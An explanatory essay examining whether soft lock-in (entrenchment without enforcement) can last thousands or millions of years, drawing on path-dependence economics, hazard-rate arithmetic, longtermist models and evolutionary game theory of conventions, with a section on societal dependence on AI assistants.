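# Whether soft lock-in can last at civilizational timescales

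## What is soft lock-in, and how long is a civilizational timescale?

Soft lock-in occurs when a technology, institution, firm or set of values is entrenched without anyone enforcing it. People stay because they would lose something by leaving, because they have built habits around what they use, or because each expects everyone else to stay. Examples include the standard keyboard layout and a bank that customers complain about but don't leave. Hard lock-in is entrenchment maintained by an actor or system that is able and willing to block the alternatives, as when a state bans rival parties. Hardening is the change from soft to hard lock-in.

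Economists have studied soft lock-in since the 1980s, mostly over years or decades. Philosophers and others who write about the long-term future ask whether some features of society could stay fixed for thousands or even millions of years, but they usually have an enforcer in mind, such as a world government. Neither group has examined at length whether entrenchment could last that long without an enforcer. Innovation, competition and the turnover of generations might erode it, or it might reinforce itself until it is permanent for all practical purposes.

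### What counts as lock-in

The word "soft" has no settled meaning. Persson and Linåker (2024), in *Soft-lockins in Public Sector Acquisitions of Open Source Software-solutions*, use it fairly narrowly, for dependence on one supplier of open source software. Their case is a platform for online municipal services that began as an EU-financed project of five municipalities in 2012. More than 190 municipalities in one country now use it, about 65 percent of the country's total, and a single company still hosts it for them. Other suppliers are free to compete, but a potential supplier who examined the code in 2019 found thin documentation and no automated tests, and a municipality with its own programmers reached similar conclusions in 2022. The customers added to the problem, since some tenders set requirements that only incumbents could meet and officials preferred familiar problems to an unknown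 future. This is one case based on nine interviews, but it is a good example of the broader phenomenon, in which people are legally free to leave an arrangement but rarely do.

Other writers define "lock-in" itself in different ways. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, uses the word only for past choices that make the alternatives effectively inaccessible, which would exclude most of what economists have called lock-in. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) requires only that a choice be difficult to reverse, and attributes the difficulty more to coordination, sunk costs and organizational routine than to technical superiority. *Position*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues, defines "AI Lock-In" as the process by which people who rely heavily on AI lose the ability to manage without it.

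Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) give the most careful definition for very long periods in *AGI and Lock-in*, where they ask whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make extremely stable institutions possible. They define a feature of the world as locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of similar civilizations run their course. Human extinction meets this definition, as does "global value lock-in", a moment after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

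Finnveden and colleagues deliberately wrote this definition without reference to force or to anyone's ability to leave. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) had described lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilization's future are "almost impossible to change", and they object that this requires specifying who would be doing the changing. If a society builds AI guardians that dislike a certain reform, whether the society can still reform depends on whether the guardians count as part of it. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their own definition puts a rash decision to freeze one person's opinions in the same class as a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

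In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests a state that society cannot escape. This excludes cases he regards as central, in which people with power could change their society at any time but never do. Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small accidental ones. MacAskill calls it persistent when the effect lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime and predictably changes how good one should expect the future to be.

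"They could leave but never will" often describes soft lock-in, but not perfectly. Whether lock-in is soft or hard depends on whether anyone can and would stop the people who want out, and the answer may differ between people in the same society. A dictator who could liberalize tomorrow but never does is free to change course, but the dictator's subjects are not, so the lock-in is hard for them.

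### Why people stay

An option has increasing returns if it becomes more attractive as more people use it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models this with people who arrive one after another and choose between two technologies. In a numerical example from Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*, some people get 10 from technology A and 8 from B when neither has any users, and the rest have the opposite preference. Every ten earlier adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value for everybody. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, this added value outweighs the difference in taste, and even people who prefer B do better choosing A. Which technology wins therefore depends on who happens to arrive early. A familiar example is the QWERTY keyboard. According to the economic historian Paul David, typing schools happened to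 teach eight-finger typing on QWERTY first, so offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and more people then learned on those machines.

Researchers disagree about whether this can trap people in something bad. In a variant of the model, everybody has the same tastes. A starts with a value of 10 and gains 1 per ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. After 90 adoptions B would be worth 31 and A only 19, yet each newcomer finds A better and takes it. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that somebody who sees this coming can make money by preventing it. The owner of B can sell below cost to the first customers and recover the loss later. They also cited ergonomic studies that put the advantage of the Dvorak keyboard, QWERTY's best-known rival, at two to six percent at most. Puffert answers that the remedy needs foresight, which is scarcest when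 a technology is new. Liebowitz and Margolis's objection gains some force over centuries, since there is more time for someone to notice the better option. But their remedy also needs an owner who profits from the change, which a custom or a moral norm doesn't have.

Network effects are one source of increasing returns. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer 2005) explains that they arise when each user's benefit from a product grows with the number of other users. A telephone, for example, is useless if nobody else has one. The effect can also be indirect. A computer with many owners attracts more and better software, which benefits each owner.

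A switching cost is what a user loses in money, effort, data or contacts by moving to an alternative. Changing banks takes time and paperwork, so a customer may stay with a worse bank to avoid it. Unlike a network effect, this would discourage the customer from leaving even if the bank had no other customers. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, point out that switching costs also give a seller market power over its existing customers. Switching costs can be high even when a service is free. A 2026 competition-policy document on the OECD's website lists trapped data, lost social connections and the need to relearn an interface among the obstacles to leaving digital services.

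Self-fulfilling expectations can keep people locked in even when switching is easy. If everyone in a group of friends would prefer a different messaging app but expects the others to stay, each stays, and the expectation proves correct. Reputation can reinforce such expectations. Klemperer notes that buyers may all settle on a low-quality product because each expects the others to choose the firm that succeeded last time. This kind of entrenchment may be more brittle than it looks, because a change in expectations can be enough to end it.

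### Three things that can persist

An incumbent is the firm, institution or practice that currently holds the leading position. The forces that hold users in place do not always protect it. Klemperer describes markets where switching costs are high and a firm must charge old and new customers the same price. In these markets, the firm with the most captive customers gains more by raising its price than by seeking new buyers. Its high price leaves room for a newcomer, so large market shares tend to shrink. Network effects, by contrast, protect incumbents because expectations favor established firms, and a rival with an incompatible network often finds it nearly impossible to enter.

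A structure may remain concentrated after its leader falls. For example, if network effects reward whichever firm is ahead, one dominant firm can replace another while the market stays just as concentrated. Counting how often leading firms fall would then show constant change, even though the number of firms that matter stays the same.

A value or practice can outlive every organization that carries it. The standard railway gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches between the rails, comes from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. The engineer George Stephenson knew it from there and used it for the first modern railways. Puffert reports that more than half of the world's railway routes still have this gauge some two hundred years later, although none of the original equipment remains in use and engineers have usually favored a broader gauge. Track and wheels wear out at different times, so each replacement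 has to fit what is already there. A railway that changed its gauge on its own could also no longer exchange trains with its neighbors.

How long soft lock-in lasts can therefore differ between companies, market structures and values. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill treats the persistence of values as much more important than that of any particular person or regime.

A lasting arrangement may also be worth keeping. A shared track gauge saves railways money, even if a different gauge would work better. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want to secure basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may be needed to stop bad values from taking hold permanently. They see promise in institutions that resist change except through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

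### The timescales

Four lengths of time need separate treatment.

- Decades are the scale of products, careers and most business competition, and most of the economic evidence belongs here.
- Centuries are long enough for everyone who made the original choice to have died. Stephenson's gauge has lasted about two, and the liberal values of the US Constitution, in modified but recognizable form, about two and a half.
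- A thousand years is where a civilizational timescale begins. Intentions are a poor guide at this range: the "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years.
- A million years is the scale of the boldest claims. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilization on Earth could be built to stay stable for millions of years, since it could accept complete stagnation.

Railway gauges have persisted for two centuries, which is a fifth of a thousand years and a five-thousandth of a million, so even the best-known cases of path dependence provide little direct evidence about the longest timescale. Finnveden and colleagues are confident about institutions that somebody designs for stability and equips to defend themselves. They mention only briefly that the world's values might plausibly stabilize by default once invention and human aging had ended.

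### Three fates of one dependence

Suppose most people, offices and schools in a society take their advice from a handful of AI assistants, though nobody has ordered them to.

Dependence on AI assistants might decay, but the evidence for this concerns only dependence on particular suppliers. A society whose members changed assistants every year would still take its advice from assistants. Messer (2026) reports in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* that the share of enterprises running three or more families of AI models has risen from 68 to 81 percent, and a firm that already runs three can drop one fairly easily. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) says that companies that write their own software with AI are less tightly bound than users of older business software, because several AI providers offer comparable capabilities and the code stays portable. Sobrado (2026)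 describes in *AI Just Broke Vendor Lock-in* how AI can also do the tedious work of moving a business from one software supplier to another. Users can also transfer some of what an assistant remembers about them. According to Tecnobits' *Memory lock-in in AI* (2026), Anthropic's Claude can import what ChatGPT or Gemini has stored.

Or the dependence might compound with use. In an article on chatbots that remember their users, CJR (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying, "The more you use it, the more useful it becomes." Institutions also build on the tools they buy. UNSW Sydney, for example, is providing ChatGPT to more than 80,000 students and staff. In *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don't Need AI Lock-In*, Smith (2026) warns that such a purchase can gradually become the institution's architecture.

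*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts Arthur's model to this situation. The value to each person of delegating work to AI is

U(n) = P(n)/C + r·n

where n is the number of people who delegate, P the quality of the results, C the effort involved and r the gain from doing as others do. Quality falls as n grows, because errors slip through and people lose the skill to catch them. But U keeps rising as long as r is larger than the quality lost with each additional user, divided by C. While that holds, every newcomer makes delegation more attractive to the next person even though the results are getting worse.

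Changes in values could slow in a similar way. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a loop in which institutions influence users, users influence the AI, and the AI influences institutions, with each step anchoring the next to older norms. Both papers are theoretical, so they show that compounding is coherent but not how strong it is in any actual society.

Soft lock-in hardens only if someone also uses the dependence to keep people from leaving. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a gradual loss of choice as the most capable models come from a few companies, and lists what a departing customer may have to redo, such as retraining a model or staff. This is still soft lock-in. It would begin to harden if a supplier refused to release users' stored histories to competitors, or if a government could no longer run its services without a company's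 assistants and outlawed an alternative under pressure from that company.

If soft lock-in can be hardened, it only has to last until someone hardens it. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes a hypothetical world government that is secure for ten years, uses that time to secure itself for another twenty, and then uses those twenty to gain forty more. A company or ruling coalition could begin the same process with people who depend on it only because leaving is inconvenient. A dependence that would have faded within fifty years could then shape the next million, if someone hardened it first.

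## How rarely must change happen for a state to last millennia?

How long soft lock-in lasts depends on how often something happens that could end it. The hazard rate, written h, is the chance that something still in place ends within the next year. If h never changes, the chance that the thing is still there after t years is

S(t) = exp(−ht)

This is called the survival curve. (Strictly, h is a continuous rate here, but at low values the two definitions give nearly the same number.) If the hazard is constant, the curve falls by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time, so the half-life is fixed at about 0.69/h.

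If a leading firm has a half-life of ten years, its yearly hazard is about 0.07. A thousand years contains a hundred half-lives, so the firm's chance of still leading at the end is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. With a half-life of a century, the chance would be 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. An even chance of lasting 1,000 years needs a yearly hazard of about 0.0007, and an even chance of lasting a million years needs about 0.0000007. A 90 percent chance needs hazards six to seven times lower.

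These numbers are hard to meet, partly because the hazards from independent threats add up. If each of seven threats would end an arrangement about once in 10,000 years, their combined hazard is about 0.0007 per year.

But a structure can have a much lower hazard than the organizations inside it. For example, when the firm with the ten-year half-life falls, another dominant firm might take its place 99 times out of 100. The hazard for the concentrated market would then be a hundredth of the firm's 0.07 per year, so the concentration would have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, through about 70 changes of leader.

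### When nobody knows the hazard

Nobody knows the hazard of a real institution, and a single case is little evidence of it. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) discusses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n trials without a failure, someone who began with no idea of the failure rate should put the chance of failure on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). Stephenson's railway gauge has lasted about 200 years, so, counting each year as a trial, its chance of ending next year would be 1/202, or about 0.005. The estimate would fall to 0.0007 only after the gauge had lasted more than 1,400 years. Researchers measure the hazards of firms and states by pooling many cases, which helps only if the cases are reasonably alike.

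Laplace's own model gives the gauge about a 17 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 years, because it allows for the possibility that the true hazard is far below 0.005. Simply putting 0.005 into the formula for S(t) would be a mistake, since it ignores that possibility and gives a chance of only 0.7 percent.

A simpler example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose an arrangement's yearly hazard is equally likely to be 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 or 1/10,000. The corresponding chances of lasting 1,000 years are practically zero, 0.005 percent, 37 percent and 90 percent, which average about 32 percent. Averaging the hazards first gives 0.028, and an arrangement with that constant hazard would have about one chance in a trillion of lasting 1,000 years.

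If a large population of arrangements is divided equally among the four hazards, those with the highest hazards disappear quickly. After 1,000 years, about 71 percent of the survivors have a hazard of 1/10,000 and nearly all the rest have 1/1,000. The average hazard among survivors falls from 0.028 at the start to 0.002 after a century and 0.0004 after a millennium, even though no individual arrangement becomes more secure.

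The 32 percent depends on putting a quarter of the weight on a hazard of 1/10,000, so it shouldn't be taken as an estimate for anything real. Ord considers the case where every hazard between zero and some maximum K is equally likely, and finds that the chance of surviving t years approaches 1/(Kt). With K at 1/10, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is only 1 percent, because nine tenths of the weight is on hazards above 1/100. Both starting points look like reasonable ways to express ignorance, but their results differ by a factor of 32.

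In this kind of argument, the estimated chance of lasting a million years depends mostly on how much weight one gives to hazards very close to zero. With the four hazards above, even the most durable arrangement has only an exp(−100) chance of lasting that long. If one adds a fifth possibility, a hazard of one in a million, and weights all five equally, the chance rises to about 7 percent. Ord shows more generally that if the hazard is certain to exceed some fixed minimum, however small, the survival curve eventually becomes an ordinary exponential. He also warns against extrapolating far beyond the longest lifespans on record, since something nobody has modeled may cut off the extreme values.

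### Does age make a state more durable?

People often notice that old things tend to last, and infer that age strengthens them. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, explain why this doesn't follow. Former prisoners are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. Perhaps each person gradually reforms, but there may also be two kinds of people whose hazards never change. If a share π(t) of those who have not yet reoffended belongs to the group with hazard h₁, and the rest have hazard h₂, an observer sees

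h(t) = π(t)·h₁ + (1 − π(t))·h₂

In one example, 80 percent of people start in a riskier group with a hazard (h₁) of 0.06, and the rest have a hazard (h₂) of 0.01. The observed hazard begins at 0.05 and falls to about 0.022 by time 50, only because most of the riskier group has dropped out.

Ord calls this an evidential increase in robustness rather than a causal one, because the observer has learned that the thing was durable all along. Even when everything is wearing out, older things still have longer expected futures if hazards grow as some power of time and nobody knows how large they were to begin with. The effect disappears if hazards grow exponentially, as they do in human old age. A record in which old institutions rarely fail is therefore compatible with entrenchment that compounds, stays constant or slowly weakens.

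Ord suggests telling these apart by inspecting individual objects closely or running repeated experiments on one of them. Nobody can rerun the adoption of the QWERTY keyboard, but one could check whether a particular network became harder to leave over its lifetime, or whether equally strong challengers did worse against it later than earlier. Either finding would be much better evidence of compounding than the network's age.

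Increasing returns give a reason to expect a real fall in the hazard in some cases. How much this helps a state last over long periods depends on how the hazard falls. The three cases below all start at a hazard of 0.01 a year.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.01 | 0.005% | practically zero |
| Falls as 1/(100 + t) | 9% | 0.01% |
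| Halves every century | 24% | 24% |

In the last case, the hazards for all future years sum to only 1.44, so an arrangement that survives the first few centuries will probably never end. Ord notes that there is some chance of lasting forever whenever this sum is finite. In the middle case, the hazard also falls towards zero, but too slowly for the sum to be finite, so the arrangement is certain to end eventually. An arrangement that gets harder to leave every year can therefore last forever only if the difficulty keeps growing fast enough. The hazard would really fall for the hypothetical world government whose secure terms keep doubling, an example of what MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, calls "lock-in escape velocity".

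### Tarsney's model

The most developed use of this arithmetic for the far future comes from the ethical debate over longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions affect the very distant future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) asks whether this view can be right if such effects tend to fade. He compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries, which he credits with 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on research to prevent pandemics that could destroy civilization. The hope is that, because of this research, civilization will exist in the far future when it otherwise would not.

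Tarsney calls the events that would cancel such a difference "exogenous nullifying events". Some are negative, such as a later war that destroys the civilization anyway. Others are positive, such as the evolution of another intelligent species that would have filled the gap. After either kind, it no longer matters whether the original effort succeeded. Time starts 1,000 years from now, at t = 0, and the expected value of the research is

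EV = p · ∫ [vₑ + vₛ·n(st)] · exp(−rt) dt

where the integral runs until the last stars burn out in about 10¹⁴ years. The parts are as follows.

- p is the amount by which the money raises the chance that civilization exists at t = 0. Tarsney uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He supposes that all human labor over the next 1,000 years could raise the chance by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of that labor.
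- vₑ is the value produced on Earth each year, which he keeps at roughly its present level of 6 billion years of healthy life.
- vₛ is the value produced each year around each settled star, equivalent to 300 million people living happy lives.
- n(st) is the number of stars within distance st of Earth, where s is the speed of settlement, a tenth of the speed of light. Settlement begins at t = 0. The settled volume grows with the cube of time, which is why Tarsney calls this the cubic growth model, though stars become much sparser beyond the Milky Way.
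- r is the yearly rate of nullifying events, so exp(−rt) is the chance that none has happened by time t.

The research is the better option if nullifying events happen less than about once every 7,400 years (r below about 0.000135). Tarsney considers this rate towards the high end of what is plausible over the long run, so he thinks the true rate could well be lower but doesn't consider this obvious.

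Near this threshold the value of the research is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴, because a difference that lasts ten times as long also reaches a thousand times as many stars. This makes the threshold not very sensitive to p, the most speculative guess in the model. If p were 10,000 times larger, the threshold would rise only about tenfold. The assumption that people will settle other stars matters far more. In Tarsney's steady state model they never do, and the threshold drops to about 0.000000012. It goes back up to 0.006 under his less pessimistic assumptions that p is 10⁻¹⁰ and that the solar system eventually supports a hundred times as much value as today.

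A difference that fades at a rate of 0.000135 per year has a half-life of about 5,100 years and essentially no chance of lasting a million, so a hazard this low does not make something permanent. The research comes out ahead at this rate because the stakes grow so quickly, and 99 percent of its value has arrived after about 74,000 years. The threshold also applies only to this comparison. Tarsney expects r to be higher for efforts to reform institutions or change values, since later people can undo a reform fairly easily or achieve it themselves if the first attempt fails.

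If every country would have settled on Stephenson's gauge within a century anyway, his choice made a difference for only a century, even if the gauge itself lasts forever. Tarsney's r covers both the events that end a state and the events that would have brought it about anyway, but whether soft lock-in can last depends only on the events that end a state.

### The washing-out objection

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use "washing-out hypothesis" for the idea that the expected differences between our options shrink fast enough over time that near-term effects usually decide which option is best. The hypothesis is about what someone could expect in advance. They reject the stronger claim that actions have no lasting effects, since even trivial choices may alter the course of history in ways nobody could have foreseen.

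Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* distinguishes two reasons why expected effects might shrink. The first, which he calls rapid diminution, is that effects may not persist. Hiroshima and Nagasaki, for example, had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. The second, the only one he calls "washing out", is that effects may persist but nobody can tell whether they will be good or bad, so the possibilities largely cancel. Rome's destruction of Carthage had a major influence on the modern world, but Thorstad thinks it is very hard to say even now whether that influence was for the better.

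The cancellation has a simple mathematical form, which Thorstad borrows from work on discounting. Suppose someone starts out expecting an action to have no net effect on the future, then receives a noisy forecast that it will produce a value of s. The reasonable estimate is D·s, where

D = 1/(1 + noise variance/prior variance)

The prior variance measures how widely the true values of such actions are spread. The forecast gets half the weight if the noise variance equals the prior variance, and a hundredth if the noise variance is 99 times as large. In *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, Webb (2021) models this noise as increasing with the forecast's time horizon, so distant benefits can have a negligible effect on the decision even if they are large.

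Only rapid fading counts against long-lasting soft lock-in. Unpredictability makes the outcome hard to steer, but a custom could hold for 10,000 years even if nobody could have predicted which custom it would be or whether it would do more good than harm.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that the world may be able to enter "persistent states", conditions it can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time. If some of these states are better than others, and people can now affect which one the world enters, their influence need not fade. Human extinction is the clearest example, and Forethought's essay on path dependence notes that many people who accept the washing-out objection make an exception for it. Greaves and MacAskill also suggest a world run by a superintelligent AI that can copy itself indefinitely and monitor everyone. The reply is valid, but it can't show that any given state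 is persistent, because it includes persistence in the definition. The two examples also tell us little about a living society that is free to change, since extinction needs nobody to maintain it and the AI ruler is an enforcer.

### What a constant rate assumes

With a constant r, a state that has lasted 900,000 years is as likely to end next year as a new one is. Tarsney assumes a constant rate partly for simplicity and partly because he wants assumptions unfavorable to longtermism. He points out that uncertainty about r already makes the effective rate fall over time, as in the example with four hazards. Defenders of persistence usually hold the stronger view that the true rate will fall.

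Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, by MacAskill, lists possible causes of lock-in, including institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence, a global concentration of power, the first immortal beings and the ability to modify oneself in lasting ways. He thinks such developments are fairly likely within our lifetimes, though he isn't very confident. AI enforcement would produce hard lock-in, and concentrated power easily could. Immortality is more relevant to soft lock-in, because it could remove a source of change without anyone suppressing dissent.

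Tarsney's formula also assumes that the rate is independent of the choice being evaluated, and soft lock-in may well violate this assumption. A society that takes all its advice from a few AI assistants might encounter fewer rival ideas, which would lower the rate. It might also be more fragile, if one shared error could discredit all the assistants at once.

There is decent reason to doubt that the rate will fall very far. Tarsney observes that the dangers that most worry people today were mostly unimaginable a century ago, so new ones may appear as old ones recede. The same could be true of whatever disrupts a settled way of life. Even if every known source of change disappeared, a single unknown one that struck on average once in 100,000 years would reduce the chance of lasting a million years to about one in 22,000.

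## Can a population leave a shared convention without being forced?

A convention is a practice that people follow mainly because others follow it, such as driving on the right. Nobody gains by being the first to leave, so in some mathematical models a settled convention has a hazard of zero. Changing one or two assumptions can make the population certain to leave eventually, after a wait that may range from a few weeks to longer than the age of the universe.

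### Urns

The simplest model of self-reinforcement is the Pólya urn, which dates from the 1920s and is named after the mathematician George Pólya. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with a new ball of the same color, and repeats forever. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second red raises it to 3/4. The early draws therefore matter a lot. After ten thousand draws, one more ball hardly changes the mixture, so the share of red settles down.

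Chance determines where the share settles. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) explains that every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and that researchers in many fields have rediscovered this result under different names. Economists call it lock-in. Neither color disappears, though. If red settles at 80 percent, black still comes up in a fifth of the draws.

One color takes over completely only if the reinforcement is stronger than in Pólya's urn. Suppose the chance of drawing a color that has k balls is proportional to k^β, so that β = 1 gives Pólya's urn. According to *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (2023), every draw eventually comes up the same color if and only if β is greater than 1. If red has n balls and black is stuck at k, the chance that the next ball is black is roughly (k/n)^β. As n grows, these chances add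 up to a finite total only if β is greater than 1. Similarly, an arrangement with a falling hazard has a chance of lasting forever only if its hazard adds up to a finite total over time.

Pólya's urn loses its lock-in if each draw also adds a smaller number of balls of the other color, as in Bernard Friedman's variant. Pemantle gives the example of adding 1,000 balls of the color drawn and one of the other. The share of red still always approaches one half, though many people expect the early leader to stay ahead.

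It approaches one half very slowly. After n draws, the expected distance from one half shrinks roughly as n^(−2/1001), so halving the distance requires about 10¹⁵⁰ times as many draws as have already happened. Anyone watching this urn would think the early lead was permanent. If each draw added nine balls of one color and one of the other, 32 times as many draws would halve the distance.

### What makes a choice irreversible

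Arthur's 1989 adoption model adds differences in taste. In Puffert's numerical example, people get a benefit of 10 from their favorite technology and 8 from the other, plus 1 for every ten earlier adoptions of the one they choose. Taste stops mattering once either technology, A or B, leads by more than 20 adoptions. Until then, if the two tastes are equally common, each newcomer is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Once either technology's lead passes 20, it can only grow, so the process has reached an absorbing state, which it cannot leave.

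*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix to a journal article, calculates the odds by treating the model as a standard gambling problem. With the numbers above, A's chance of winning when it leads by x adoptions is (x + 21)/42, so a lead of only 7 gives it a two-thirds chance. If the two start level, the market takes 441 adoptions on average to lock in. Luck matters much less when tastes are uneven; if 55 percent of newcomers prefer A, it wins about 98.5 percent of the time.

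The absorbing state depends on some strong assumptions. In Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the model, people who adopt a technology keep it for good, so A's lead never shrinks. If enough users abandoned A to bring its lead back under 20, people would again choose according to their tastes.

The model also has no third technology. After 1,000 adoptions, A is worth 110 to the people who like it best, so a newcomer C would have to be worth more than 110 to its first user. This threshold keeps rising only because the bonus from other people's adoptions has no limit. If the bonus stopped at 5 points, A would never be worth more than 15, and a technology worth 16 on its own could enter at any later date. If it stopped below 2 points, it could never outweigh the difference in taste, and there would be no lock-in. Arthur notes that two technologies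 can share a market once their returns level off. Real network benefits probably level off in many cases, since few people need to call every other user.

### How often is lock-in both costly and fixable?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early events can have lasting effects, but they think these effects are usually harmless or unavoidable. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it. Other choices turn out badly in ways nobody could have foreseen. They doubt that people often stay with an inferior option when a better one is known and worth switching to.

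They argue that an inferior technology can win only through an unlikely combination of ignorance and knowledge. In Arthur's example, A is better for the first users and B is better once there are many. If everyone's benefit depends on the final number of users, and everyone can see that this number will be large, choosing B is a stable outcome from the start. For A to win, most adopters must know little beyond their own immediate payoff. But somebody must know that B is better, or the mistake would be unavoidable, and that person must fail to make money from the knowledge.

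Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical case is the competition between two videotape formats, Sony's Beta and VHS. The appendix on Arthur's model cites VHS as an inferior technology that won. They report that Sony began selling its Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for about two years. VHS arrived there in the summer of 1977 in a machine that could record for four hours, and within months it was outselling Beta. The VHS cassette was larger and held more tape, so it could always offer a better combination of picture quality and playing time. This is good evidence that an early lead can be overcome, but most people who would eventually own a video recorder had not yet bought one.

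The objection is weaker as a reason to expect that lock-in won't last, because nobody has a motive to change a harmless convention. Arthur mentions a 1433 clock in Florence cathedral whose hands turn anticlockwise, a practice that disappeared after about 1550. Clockwise hands have been standard ever since, although the other direction would have worked as well.

Liebowitz and Margolis also conclude that if coordinating all the owners of video recorders would take more effort than the better format is worth, staying put is efficient. That may be the right way to judge a market, but the owners are still locked in. Their evidence comes mostly from commercial products. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) find no empirical support for lock-in to inferior products in private markets, but add that less is known outside those markets, where customs and moral norms belong.

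### When people occasionally deviate

Arthur's newcomers always choose the option that is best for them at that moment. Two 1993 papers, Kandori, Mailath and Rob's *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* and Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions*, add a small chance in every period that people do something else. They may do so by mistake, as a deliberate experiment, or because they are newcomers who don't know the local practice.

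Suppose everyone in a group deals with everyone else. Two people who both use convention A gain 1 each, two who both use convention B gain 3 each, and two who use different conventions gain nothing. If a share p of the group uses B, then B brings 3p on average and A brings 1 − p, so B is at least as good once p reaches 25 percent. Everyone starts on A. In each round, each person independently has a 5 percent chance of switching to B. If fewer than a quarter switch, they gain less than those still using A and go back to it. If a quarter or more switch in the same round, the rest follow them to B.

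In a group of 20, at least five people must deviate at once. The chance of this is about 0.003 per round, so the average wait is a little under 400 rounds. In a group of 100, at least 25 people must deviate at once, and the chance falls to about 2 in 100 billion per round. The average wait grows roughly tenfold for every ten people added. With one round a week, 20 people would leave A after about seven and a half years on average, 40 people after about 900 years and 100 people after about a billion years. For 1,000 people, the wait would be around 10⁹⁹ rounds.

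Returning to A is much harder, because 75 percent of the group would have to deviate at once. Even for 20 people, the chance is about 4 in 10¹⁶ per round. Over a long enough period, the group therefore spends nearly all its time on B. Game theorists call a state stochastically stable if the group still spends a substantial share of its time there as deviations become extremely rare. In simple games with two conventions, the stochastically stable one is usually the "risk-dominant" one, which is the better choice for someone who thinks the others are equally likely to follow either. A convention that would be better for everyone can lose out if a person who follows it alone does badly enough.

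State A in this example is metastable, meaning that the group can leave it but stays for a very long time because leaving requires a rare coincidence. *Metastability in Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (Avrachenkov and Borkar, 2018) gives the physical example of supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it. We can't directly observe whether a state is metastable or absorbing, because a group that has used A for five hundred years looks the same in both cases.

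### What shortens the wait

The billion-year figure depends heavily on the details of the example. The table gives rough average waits for 100 people under different assumptions. B is three times as good as A in every case.

| Change to the example | Wait to leave A |
|---|---|
| None | 55 billion rounds |
| The chance of deviating is 10 percent instead of 5 | 76,000 rounds |
| 15 of the 100 people always use B | 100 rounds |
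| Each person deals only with two neighbors | 10 rounds |
| People try B more often as it spreads | 7 rounds |

Doubling the chance that someone deviates from a convention reduces the wait for the population to leave it from a billion years to about 1,500. Nobody knows that chance to within a factor of two for any real convention, so such models can't predict how long a particular one will last. The chance may also depend on the convention itself. People badly served by a convention probably experiment more, which would make bad conventions less durable than good ones.

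In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) found that history largely determines what people do when everyone in a large population is equally likely to meet everyone else. When people deal with only a few neighbors, the risk-dominant convention can take over. If the 100 people stand in a circle and each deals only with the person on either side, one neighbor using B exceeds the 25 percent threshold. A single person using B is therefore enough to make both neighbors prefer it, and they then affect the people beyond them. If each person has a 5 percent chance of deviating, this begins in about five places in the first round. A larger circle has more starting points, so the wait hardly grows with the population.

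According to *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion*, a recurrent theme in this research is that interaction among small close-knit groups gives an innovation local footholds from which it can spread. It spreads from a foothold only if people at the edge want to adopt it. If the innovation were slightly worse than the existing convention, having one neighbor who used it would not be enough to make someone switch, and the cluster would not grow. Local contact therefore does much more to remove inferior conventions than to replace one good convention with another.

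People may also be able to choose their neighbors. In the *Local Conventions* model, people choose both where to live and which practice to follow, and only efficient practices survive. Someone who prefers B doesn't have to persuade a quarter of the people around them if they can move to a place where others already use it. This works only if such a place can exist and moving there doesn't cut people off from the contacts they need.

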